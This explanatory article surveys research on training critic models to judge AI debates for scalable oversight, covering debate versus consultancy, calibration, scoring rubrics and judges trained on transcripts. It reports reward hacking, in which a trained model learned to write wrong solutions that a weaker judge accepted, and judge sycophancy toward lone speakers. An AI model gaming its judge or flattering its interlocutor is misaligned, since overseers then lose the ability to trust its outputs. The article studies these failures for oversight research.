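# Training a critic model on debates to score the reasoning of other AI agents

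## The job of a critic that scores other agents' reasoning

A critic is a language model that reads the reasoning of another AI agent and returns a score for how sound it is, sometimes with a written criticism. The critic acts as a judge when it decides which side of a debate wins or whether a proposed answer is right. Developers can either prompt a general-purpose model to do the scoring or fine-tune a model for the job, which means continuing its training on examples of the task. Fine-tuning costs more, and there is little direct evidence on whether it improves the scores.

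*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes an exchange that shows what a critic's job involves. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued over whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both could quote from an article on the subject, and both quoted the same sentence, which says that the cystic duct and the common hepatic duct unite to form the common bile duct. One copy concluded that the cystic duct is part of the common bile duct and therefore the same thing, while the other concluded that the sentence describes separate structures. A third model, with no access to the article, had to decide how far to trust each.

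The second copy is right. Both copies start from the same true premise, but one step of the first copy's argument is wrong because a duct can help to form another duct without being identical to it. Checking quotations would not expose that error. The experiment's quotation checker did label the first copy's passage "unverified", probably because an ellipsis broke the exact match with the article, but a critic that marked the argument down only for that label would reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

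### Where the scores go

Settling a debate is the most obvious use. Another is to weight votes. Suppose five agents answer a question, three saying A and two saying B. A plain majority picks A. If a critic scores the three arguments for A at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the two for B at 0.9 and 0.8, then B wins by 1.7 to 0.7. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R(q, y_i)\cdot \mathbf{1}[y_i = a]$$

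Here $R(q, y_i)$ is the score for solution $y_i$ to question $q$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[y_i = a]$ equals 1 when that solution gives answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The rule adds up the scores of the solutions that give each answer and picks the answer with the largest total.

Plain voting can already be more accurate than a single agent. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them is right about 68% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows. But agents in a debate are often unlikely to be independent. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 studies, found that about four in five of the systems it catalogued ran every agent on the same underlying model, and copies of one model are likely to share mistakes. A critic that weights the agents' votes can overturn a shared mistake,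 provided it does not share the mistake too.

The third use is as a reward when training another model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and had a weaker Gemini model judge its solutions. They sampled the judge eight times per solution and averaged the votes, so a solution that won six of the eight earned a reward of 0.75. The model being trained soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking. Adding an opponent that attacked each solution kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the opponent and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded directly from the answer key. The judge was not trained during these runs, so the experiment measures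 how much a judge's errors reduce the trained model's accuracy, but not whether training the judge would remove those errors.

When a judge's verdicts are used to train another model, accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the first error rewards flawed reasoning, so the model learns to use it, while the second only withholds a reward.

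### Two things called debate

In their review, Motger and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of debate among AI agents, and the word covers two different activities. In one, several agents propose answers, read each other's reasoning, revise, and then vote or converge to produce a better group answer. In the other, which goes back to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, agents argue before a judge, who decides. This kind of debate is meant to provide oversight by helping a weaker judge, human or machine, supervise more knowledgeable models. The group made the final decision in 52.3% of the systems reviewed and a judge did so in 39.1%, though many of those judges serve to improve answers, not to provide oversight.

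The difference matters for a critic because agents in a discussion may drop their positions and agree on a wrong answer, leaving nobody to contest it. Debaters before a judge usually have to hold their side, so the transcript (the question, the answers and the speeches, as the judge sees them) contains the best case a debater could make for the wrong answer.

In a debate before a judge, the debaters may defend two rival answers, as in the bile duct case, or one may propose an answer and the other respond to it. Elasky and colleagues used the second form and let the responding model agree if it found no fault. They call that model a "critic", although it argues and does not score.

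Researchers test whether opposition helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single agent argues for an answer unopposed. The judge can usually ask questions. In one example from Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the consultant had to defend the claim that a computer program first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asked for the names of the program and the player, and for a source. The consultant named a program called Handtalk, could not name the player, and said the records were patchy. The judge noticed the evasion and correctly chose 2016, though it had no opponent to tell it the true history.

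Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat in one respect, because experimenters commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which pulls the judge's accuracy towards chance. Kenton and colleagues found a different problem when they looked only at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have picked itself. In those cases, the judge was about equally convinced whether the answer was right or wrong.

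### Whether debate helps a weaker judge

Early results were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories, each with two candidate answers. The debaters could read and quote from the stories, but the judge could not see them.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
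| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters raised the model judge's accuracy, while more persuasive consultants lowered it. The human judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates than after consultancies. But a model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, and much of what debate supplied was quotations from the story, which the judge otherwise couldn't see.

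In 2024, Kenton and colleagues therefore extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic problems where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge did not. On the other tasks the gain was small or absent, and a judge as strong as the debaters did worse after reading the debate than before.

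Results with newer models are mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, and made no difference in the other two. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recorded what judges believed before and after a debate on little-known scientific topics. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

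Model judges may have a patchy record because they lack practice. Kenton and colleagues suspected that standard training prepares a model to answer questions but leaves it unfamiliar with judging debates. Putting six worked examples in the prompt brought no significant improvement, and asking the judge to reason before its verdict either made no difference or worsened its performance. They suggested a limited amount of fine-tuning on the judging task itself, which is the idea behind a trained critic.

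### Three ways to fine-tune

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes these weights. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides current practice into three methods, and each has a version for critics.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example outputs. The developer collects inputs paired with the desired outputs and adjusts the model's weights to make those outputs more probable. For a critic, the input might be the bile duct transcript and the output the verdict "the second debater is right", perhaps with an explanation for the critic to imitate.

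In preference training, the developer takes two outputs for the same input, marks one as better, and makes the model more likely to produce it. For example, the developer would mark a criticism of the first debater that identifies the faulty step as better than one that only complains about the ellipsis. This method suits cases where people can rank two criticisms more easily than they can write a perfect one.

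In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be another model or a mechanical check, which Lambert calls a verifiable reward. With a mechanical check, the critic reads the transcript, reasons in its own words, and gives a verdict, earning 1 if the verdict matches the answer key and 0 if it does not. This avoids the need for someone to write an example explanation, but the reward does not check the critic's explanation.

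For general assistants, Lambert describes supervised fine-tuning as mostly teaching format and preference training as mostly teaching style. If the same were true of critics, a trained model could sound like a careful judge without being one, so its evaluation has to measure more than wording.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and calibration

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right: a critic that judges 100 answers and gets 80 right has an accuracy of 80%.

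Accuracy misleads when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 answers are correct and a critic calls them all correct, its accuracy is 90% even though it catches no errors. Macro-F1 guards against this by taking the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes, "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the critic is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the cases that deserve the verdict receive it. The critic in this example gets about 0.95 on the correct class and 0 on the incorrect class, for a macro-F1 of 0.47. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy tends to push a judge towards agreeing with whatever it reads. Debate's advantage in macro-F1 was 7 to 16 points in the three pairings where it helped.

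A critic is well calibrated if its confidence in its verdicts matches how often they are correct. For example, about 40 of 50 verdicts given with 80% confidence should be correct.

A critic can be accurate but badly calibrated. Suppose two critics each get 80 of 100 verdicts right. The first reports 99% confidence every time. The second reports 90% confidence on 60 verdicts, of which 54 are right, and 65% on the other 40, of which 26 are right. Only the second critic's confidence scores help a user find the doubtful cases. The first also reports 99% on its 20 mistakes, so a system relying on those scores would accept them all. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) explains that with a well-calibrated critic, a system can leave easy cases to cheap models and save expensive models or human reviewers for the uncertain ones.

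Real judges are too much like the first critic. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 14 prompted models on pairs of responses, one correct and one subtly wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were almost equally accurate, at 64.3% and 63.1%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 18.0 points for Claude and 26.4 for GPT-4.1. The gap also depends on how confidence is measured. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), one judge's internal probabilities for response A averaged 0.98 in the top band, but A was better only 61% of the time. When asked to state a probability, the judge averaged 0.88 in its top band, and A was better 76% of the time.

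Besides being calibrated, a useful critic has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Calibration does not guarantee this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that any constant confidence equal to overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated. A critic that is right 80% of the time could therefore be perfectly calibrated by reporting 80% confidence on every verdict, but those scores would not show which verdicts to doubt.

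### The question in three parts

The case for a trained critic depends on three things.

1. **Can a model learn to score reasoning at all?** Training might raise a critic's marks by teaching it quirks of the debaters it has seen, such as a tendency for the longer speech to be the honest one. That would be no use on other debaters.

2. **From what data?** Labels are cheap where an answer key exists, as in mathematics. But where a key exists one can usually do without the critic, a point that Kenton and colleagues make about judges used as rewards in their 2026 paper. The critic is most needed on questions without a key, so what it learns on checkable questions has to carry over.

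3. **Does the result beat a general-purpose model with a good prompt?** The comparison has to cover calibration as well as accuracy, and the target moves. GPT-5.2 was already right about 85% of the time in Carro and colleagues' experiment before it read a word of debate, and nobody had to train it as a critic to get there.

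## Deciding what the score should measure

A high score from a critic could mean that the agent's final answer is right, its reasoning is sound, or its argument is persuasive. Developers have to choose which of these to measure, because each needs different training labels. The three often occur together, so developers can easily train a critic on one and believe it has learned another.

Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the sixes and gets 1/4. The answer is right but the reasoning is unsound. Cancelling the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, but the correct value is about 0.38. A critic that scored only answers would give the pupil full marks for 16/64.

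Reasoning can also be unsound even when every step follows. "All metals sink in water; sodium is a metal; therefore sodium sinks" is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises. Soundness also requires true premises, and the first premise is false because sodium floats. With iron in place of sodium, the conclusion is true, but the argument is still unsound because it relies on the same false premise.

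Persuasiveness depends on the audience. An argument that the cystic duct is the common bile duct might convince a layperson but would not convince a surgeon, though it is unsound whoever hears it.

In mathematics and logic, sound reasoning guarantees a right answer, so a wrong answer proves that the reasoning has a flaw. A right answer can still come from flawed reasoning. When the evidence only makes a conclusion likely, even a wrong answer proves little about the reasoning. For example, a doctor can weigh the symptoms correctly and still miss a rare disease.

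### Right scores for the wrong reasons

When a prompted critic scores one target, another tends to affect the score. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that fluent reasoning easily sways weak judges, which then overrate wrong answers. Strong judges were more selective, but high-quality misleading reasoning could still fool them. Similarly, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research showing that larger models and models built to reason at length are harder to persuade.

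The final answer also often affects the score given to the reasoning. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared a model judge with expert graders on students' mathematics. The experts insisted on the milestones in the marking scheme, while the judge was lenient whenever a solution looked plausible or reached the correct answer. In two of the cases examined closely, the judge identified the student's key error and still gave too many marks, so better error detection would not have helped.

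A critic can also flag a faulty answer for the wrong reason. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), model reviewers looked for answers that relied on a clause no longer in force. When any complaint about a faulty answer counted as a catch, one small model caught 62% of them and another caught 76%. When the complaint had to identify the replaced clause and say that it was out of date, the figures fell to 33% and 24%. The reviewers also flagged many correct answers, so much of their apparent skill came from a tendency to flag answers whether or not they were faulty.

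One remedy is to hide the answer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) removed the final letter from responses to multiple-choice questions and asked judges whether the remaining reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. On an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges scored between 0.09 and 0.67, depending on the judge and the subject. But the remaining text could still reveal the answer, and a judge told to work out the problem first can just check whether the reasoning leads to the judge's own answer.

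A weak critic may be unable to score reasoning entirely separately from the correctness of the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* argues that a model which struggles to tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to evaluate the reasoning reliably, because both tasks draw on the same knowledge. That is plausible for a question about anatomy, but less so when a step is easier to check than the whole problem is to solve. For example, a critic can know that cancelling the 6s in 16/64 is invalid without knowing what the fraction equals. The case for having weaker critics oversee stronger agents depends on there being many problems like this.

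### Rating each reason: CRIT

Chang (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method*, proposed a scheme called CRIT, the Critical Reading Inquisitive Template, which takes an argument apart before scoring it. The model (originally GPT-3) works through these steps:

1. Find the claim.
2. List the reasons given for it.
3. Rate each reason from 1 to 10 for validity, meaning how strongly it supports the claim, and for the credibility of its source. If a reason is itself a claim taken from another document, run CRIT on that document.
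4. Come up with rival reasons against the claim and rate them in the same way.
5. Combine the ratings into one score.

The formula for the last step is

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{|R \cup R'|}\sum_{r \in R \cup R'} \gamma_r\,\theta_r$$

where $R$ is the set of supporting reasons, $R'$ the set of rival reasons, $\gamma_r$ the validity of reason $r$ and $\theta_r$ its credibility. Chang tried it on a textbook paragraph arguing for the regulation of advertising aimed at children. These are GPT-3's ratings, rescaled to run up to 1:

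| Reason | Validity | Credibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers blur the line between shows and advertisements | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Children may not see the difference, or understand that products cost money | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The advertisements often promote unhealthy food | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Rival: regulating information is difficult in practice | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

Chang dismissed the rival reason because of its low rating and averaged the other three, which gives 75%. The printed formula includes the rival reason and gives 65.5%.

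A worse problem is that the formula adds the rival's product to the total when it should count against the claim. If GPT-3 had found a devastating objection and rated it 1.0 on both scales, the score would have risen to 81.5%. A negative weight on rivals would fix this, and Chang's outline of the algorithm includes a weighted sum, but the printed formula has no weights.

Averaging makes sense when reasons support a claim independently, as they do here, because if one fails, the others still support the claim. In a proof, though, every step has to be correct. If the 16/64 argument is split into three steps, with the two harmless ones rated 1.0 and the cancellation 0.1, the average is 0.70, nearly as high as the advertising paragraph's score. For a chain of steps, the lowest rating is a better score than the mean.

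*SocraSynth* (Chang, 2024) later used CRIT to judge a debate between two copies of GPT-4 over whether to regulate the use of language models in academic research. Three OpenAI models scored the two sides on five topics. The stated aim was to assess "reasonableness" rather than truth, because many such questions have no agreed answer. The side favouring regulation won with all three judges, 37–32, 36–33 and 39–32. When the two sides swapped the roles of arguing and countering, it won with two judges, 39–36 and 38–33, and tied 38–38 with the third, which the paper counts as a win. The swap alone moved one judge's score for the opposing side from 32 to 38. Since nobody knows which side was right, agreement among the judges cannot show that they were accurate.

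*Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (Chang and Chang, 2025) describes a newer version that replaces the separate ratings with three equally weighted marks between 0 and 1, for evidence, logic and relevance. For example, the argument that pain in the small joints on both sides of the body favours chikungunya over dengue received 0.90, 0.85 and 1.00, an average of 0.92. Three judges from different model families agreed moderately well on 150 such arguments (0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The paper leaves comparison with human experts for later, so here too the evidence is only about consistency.

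CRIT's inventor has since become more cautious about scores in general. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) argue that no single number can objectively measure the quality of reasoning, and that a score measures compliance with the standard its designers declared. They reason that different claims need different tests. For example, a causal claim needs evidence about interventions, while a legal claim has to meet a burden of proof. This seems right for most debates. Mathematics is the main exception, because proof-checking software can settle whether the conclusion of a formal proof follows from its premises.

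### Adding up points: the eight-part rubric

The alternative to rating each reason is to rate the whole argument on a list of qualities. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to score debaters out of 40, with 0 to 5 points for each of eight qualities: factual grounding, logical structure, evidence quality, clarity, relevance of premises, sufficiency of premises, handling of counterarguments, and specificity.

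Much of that total has little to do with soundness. A debater who gets a zero for logical structure loses only 5 points, and can recover them with clear prose, precise details and a paragraph on objections. A short correct proof would lose points on all three.

If all agents agreed after the first round, the system accepted their answer and the judge scored nothing. Otherwise the judge scored every agent, and the answer whose supporters had the highest average score led. The agents then revised their arguments and the judge scored them again. If the same answer led both times, it won; otherwise the system fell back on majority voting. Because the rule averages scores instead of adding them, one agent with a high score can outweigh four with mediocre scores.

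Bilgin and colleagues tested this on 100 questions from each of four datasets, running every set-up five times. These are the accuracies on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, with five debaters:

| Debaters | One agent alone | Best rule without a judge | GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 55.0% | 61.6% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.6% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
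| Mix of the three | – | 76.6% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.8% | 91.4% | 91.0% |

Only the weakest debaters gained much. The other differences were well within the variation between runs, which was typically one to four points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options per question, the judge did better with every group of five debaters, but by less than two points each time. On questions about contracts, a single Qwen or GPT-5-mini agent did better than any debate between copies of itself, with or without a judge.

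The gain with Phi-4-mini is hard to attribute to the rubric, because the judge was far stronger than the debaters. GPT-5-mini answers 90.8% of these questions correctly on its own. When it rates "factual grounding", it can check each argument against its own knowledge and give more points to agents that reach the answer it would have picked. When GPT-5-mini judged copies of itself, and so had no more knowledge than the debaters, the gain disappeared, but those debaters were already right about nine times in ten, so the judge had little room to improve the result.

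The debate reached 68.4% accuracy, about 22 points below what the judge achieved by answering the questions itself, partly because the judge could choose only among answers that the debaters had proposed. Anyone with such a judge would get better answers by asking it directly. A useful control would be to show the judge each agent's answer without the argument. If it picked the right answer just as often, the scores would not reflect the reasoning.

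### A score with a veto

*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter rubric. A judge gives 1 to 3 points each for following instructions, quality of justification, and grounding in evidence, for a total of 3 to 9. The judge also flags critical failures, such as invented evidence or a major contradiction. A flag sets the total to zero, so that points earned elsewhere can't offset the failure.

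The veto makes sense for measuring soundness, since one invented fact can ruin an otherwise good argument. But the flag also covers breaches of the debater's assigned role. In these debates about how to grade student essays, neither debater may announce a final grade, so a debater that argued soundly but announced one could score zero. A developer who wants to measure soundness would have to score adherence to the role separately.

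The researchers tested whether debaters' own confidence reveals the quality of their reasoning. If it does, a developer might not need a critic. One copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for a range of grades and another challenged the argument. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each word fragment it wrote, and GPT-5-mini then scored both debaters.

For the debater making the case, these probabilities predicted the critical-failure flag with an AUROC of 0.804. AUROC is the chance that the measure ranks a randomly chosen flagged response as more suspect than a randomly chosen unflagged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probabilities were less informative for the challenger, with an AUROC of 0.634 and a correlation with the total score of 0.20, compared with 0.35 for the debater making the case.

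Even these figures are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities, over different stretches of each response, and reported the strongest result for each role and quality. They used one judge and one kind of task, and did not report whether the judge's scores agreed with correct grades. Confidence may therefore help to pick out responses to examine more closely, particularly those from the agent proposing an answer, but it is a poor substitute for reading the argument.

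### What each target demands as a label

Correctness is the easiest target to label wherever an answer key exists. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) has the evaluator mark the answer 0 or 1 while ignoring the explanation, and score the reasoning separately from 0 to 5. Two scores are more useful than one blended score because they reveal cases such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s, where the answer gets a 1 and the reasoning gets close to 0.

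Researchers can measure how persuasive a speech is by recording whether listeners change their minds or by having people rate it. These labels are fairly easy to collect, but training a critic on them is risky because the critic would learn to reward whatever swayed that audience, including fluently stated errors.

Soundness labels take a lot of work because a competent person has to check every premise and step, then decide how much any gap matters. Experts can disagree about that even when they agree on the answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), two Thai bar examiners accepted the same candidate's conclusion, but one objected that the reasoning left out the decisive provision, while the other found the provision implicit and the reasoning adequate. Automating the labels does not remove the difficulty. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*,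 a human annotator and the scoring program each judged whether a reviewer had caught a fault for the right reason. They agreed on only 35 of 50 replies (70%), and the target was 95%.

Another way to make the task easier is to ask which of two arguments is better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that model judges often gave one answer a higher score but preferred the other in a direct comparison, probably because they don't interpret the scores consistently. Labellers still need a standard for comparing arguments, or they will choose the one they find more persuasive.

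Keramati and colleagues observe that most work on debate settles for correctness, which is unsurprising given these drawbacks. When the score is used to decide a debate or weight votes, the user wants the right answer anyway.

Using correctness to label reasoning as sound mislabels some of it, and how much depends on the type of question. Suppose that 60 of 100 agents reason soundly and get the right answer, while the other 40 reason badly and in effect guess. With four options, about 10 of the guessers will be right, so 10 of the 70 answers marked correct, or 14%, come from bad reasoning. With two options, it is 20 of 80, or 25%. If the answer is a number that nobody could guess, the share is close to zero. Correctness is therefore a better proxy for soundness on open-ended problems than on yes-or-no questions, but most debates are about two candidate answers.

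A critic trained on correctness may also learn to answer the question on its own and ignore the speeches, as GPT-5-mini may have done with Phi-4-mini's debates. This shortcut is much harder when the questions are about a text that only the debaters can read, because the critic has little evidence besides what the debaters say.

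## Training a judge on labelled debate transcripts

In two experiments, researchers have trained a language model to judge debates, and both times the judge's accuracy rose by about five percentage points. In 2023, Anthropic trained its judge to pick the answer that the researchers already knew was right. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained theirs to reproduce the verdicts of people who had read the debates. The debates were similar, so the main comparison is between what the judges learned from each kind of label.

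### A story the judge cannot read

Both teams took their questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Khan and colleagues also used. Each question is about a long text, usually a short story, and has four possible answers. QuALITY's creators checked that a reader with unlimited time would choose the intended answer. They also gave five people 45 seconds to skim the text, and counted a question as hard if fewer than half of the five answered it correctly.

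Experimenters keep two of the four answers for each debate, the right one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting. A different debater defends each answer, and only the debaters can read the story. Software checks every quotation against the story and marks whether it is genuine, so a debater can't pass off an invented passage as real.

Hiding the story from the judge is an easy way to imitate oversight of a more knowledgeable model, and the researchers can score the judge against known answers. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which uses the same set-up, overstates the effect when it argues that the judge then has to decide "solely based on the quality of the arguments". A model can often guess which of two answers is likelier before it reads a speech, and it can pick the side with the better quotation without following the argument around it.

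### What one training record contains

One of Anthropic's debates concerned a story in which a man called Dan travels with a creature called Blote in a flying machine. As a training record, it looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Rules | One answer is right; the speeches may mislead; only quotations marked as verified deserve trust |
| Question | Where did Dan bring Blote in the carrier? |
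| Answer A | The time machine factory |
| Answer B | A prison |
| Speech for A | Dan tells Blote that a firm called Time, Incorporated makes time machines, then points out a building. On arrival, Blote admires the assembly area. |
| Speech for B | Dan says "This is where they do time" and steers the machine through a barred door. |
| Quotation check | All the quotations for A passed. The main quotation for B failed. |
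| Label | B |

The quotations in the speech for the wrong answer are real, but they show only what Dan told Blote and what Blote then believed. The speech for the right answer depends on a passage that the software marked as unverified, but the check was strict enough to fail a quotation over a harmless error.

Arnesen and colleagues used debate records with nearly the same fields. In their standard format, each debater gives two speeches, and the second can answer the opponent's first. The order of the debaters is random so that the judge can't learn to favour a position on the page. Their label names a debater and adds a percentage, as in "Debater_B | 63%".

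Neither kind of record explains why its label is right. Nothing marks the step where the speech for the factory goes wrong, so the judge has to infer from many such records what winning speeches have in common. From this one it could learn the good lesson that characters in a story can be mistaken, but the label B is equally consistent with learning to distrust verified quotations.

### Known answers as labels

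Anthropic trained the judge and the debaters at the same time, starting all of them from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. For each question, the procedure was:

1. One copy of the debater wrote a speech for answer A and another copy wrote one for answer B. Neither saw the other's speech.
2. The judge read both speeches and gave each answer a logit, the raw score that a model computes before converting it into a probability.
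3. The speech for A earned a reward equal to A's logit minus B's, and the speech for B earned the reverse. Reinforcement learning then made the better-rewarded kind of speech more likely.
4. On a share of the questions, the judge was also a pupil: supervised fine-tuning made it more likely to name the right answer when shown that question and those speeches.
5. On the same questions, a second "blind" judge trained on the question, the two answers and the right answer, with no speeches at all.

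If the two answers are the only options, a difference of 2 between their logits corresponds to 88% confidence. The debaters' reward therefore depended on the judge's confidence and not on the answer key, which was used only to train the judges.

The team trained on 1,586 questions and kept back 500 for testing. These are the accuracies on the 500:

| Training step | Judge with speeches | Blind judge | Difference |
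|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The judge's rise from 73.1% to 77.7% must have something to do with the speeches, because the blind judge learned the answers to its training questions but didn't improve on new ones. The blind judge would also have improved if right answers in QuALITY tended to be longer or more cautiously worded than wrong ones, or if training on so many stories made a model better at guessing how stories go.

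With neither the story nor the debate, Claude 2 as the blind judge could pick the right answer two times in three, perhaps by judging how plausible the answers were or because some of the stories were in its original training data. Reading the speeches added only about six percentage points to that before the judge was trained on debates, and almost eleven afterwards.

Training also made the judge harder to mislead. The judge's accuracy fell sharply when the stronger of two debaters had the wrong answer. The judge from step 50 handled these debates noticeably better than earlier versions, though it was still quite susceptible.

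The blind test leaves open several other explanations for the gain. For example, the judge saw speeches from only one family of debaters. In early runs, before the judge was training alongside them, those debaters picked up a stock opening for speeches on the wrong side. A judge trained with the answer key could learn to associate such an opening with the wrong side without weighing the arguments. Testing the judge on speeches from unfamiliar debaters would show how much of the gain depends on habits like that.

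Some test material may also have leaked into training. Anthropic picked its 500 test questions at random, and QuALITY has several questions about each story, so the judge could have read quotations from a story in training and then been tested on another question about it. The blind judge never saw quotations, so it could not have benefited. The effect is probably small, because the judge was trained only to name answers. Arnesen and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping test questions that shared a story with their training transcripts.

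The size of the gain is uncertain too. With 500 questions, the standard error on an accuracy near 75% is about 1.9 points. Testing every version of the judge on the same questions makes comparisons between them more precise than this error implies, but the experiment was small and accuracy was still rising at the last step. Anthropic published no calibration figures for the judge.

### Why Arnesen and colleagues needed a trained judge

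Arnesen and colleagues at New York University trained a judge so that they could train debaters. They wanted to use the judge's confidence in the debater's side as the reward for each speech, because a probability carries more information than a win or a loss. Two speeches might both win, one with 55% confidence and the other with 90%, and the debater should learn more from the second.

GPT-4-Turbo, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, could already pick winners fairly well. In the team's informal tests, three weaker models (GPT-3.5 and two open models) did little better than chance, even when one of them had a simple trained classifier on top. But GPT-4-Turbo was still a poor source of rewards. It was overconfident when the researchers asked it for a percentage. The probabilities it assigned to each debater's name were also bunched close to 0 and 1, so a good speech and a very good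 one earned almost the same reward.

The judge was also sycophantic: it tended to agree with whoever was talking to it. In consultancy, it sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Out of 100 consultancies, 50 defend the right answer, so a judge that agrees with 72 must accept at least 22 wrong answers and can be right at most 78 times. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael recalled that the judge in an earlier experiment had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. By the same arithmetic, such a judge can be right at most about 60% of the time.

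Sycophancy matters less in a debate, where the judge hears both sides, but it matters a lot when comparing debate with consultancy. If the judge believes any lone speaker, debate will look better than consultancy mostly because of the judge's sycophancy.

### Human verdicts as labels

Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 1,611 transcripts (851 debates and 760 consultancies). Some came from an earlier experiment at the same university in which people argued, and the rest came from Khan and colleagues, whose debaters were language models. Human judges had read every transcript, and each label was the judge's verdict with a confidence between 50% and 100%. The team estimates that about 10% of the verdicts are wrong.

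Nearly half the training data were consultancies, which directly addressed sycophancy because they included many lone speakers whom a human had disbelieved. The judge's prompt also addresses it. The prompt tells the judge that the consultant is defending the wrong answer half the time, and to "reason from absence" by assuming that the consultant is on the wrong side if someone defending the right answer would have had stronger arguments.

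One group of labels doesn't quite match its transcripts. Arnesen and colleagues used only the first speech from the consultancies that Khan and colleagues had collected, to cover more questions without letting one source dominate. But the human judges had given their verdicts after the third speech. The model was therefore learning to reach from one speech a verdict that a person had reached from three, and perhaps to be as sure of it. Arnesen and colleagues accept that this could have hurt calibration. They defend the choice on the grounds that later verdicts are more accurate, and that earlier experiments had found three rounds no better than one, so the missing speeches probably added little information.

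They report that the trained judge was more accurate and better calibrated than the original GPT-4-Turbo on held-out debates and consultancies, and describe its calibration as near ideal. They present this as a chart, with no before-and-after figures in the text. The team did give figures for a preliminary version of the judge, which read debates with one speech a side:

| | Before training | After training |
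|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 74% |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives an answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A judge that always says 50% scores 0.25, so the untrained judge's probabilities were worse than no opinion at all.

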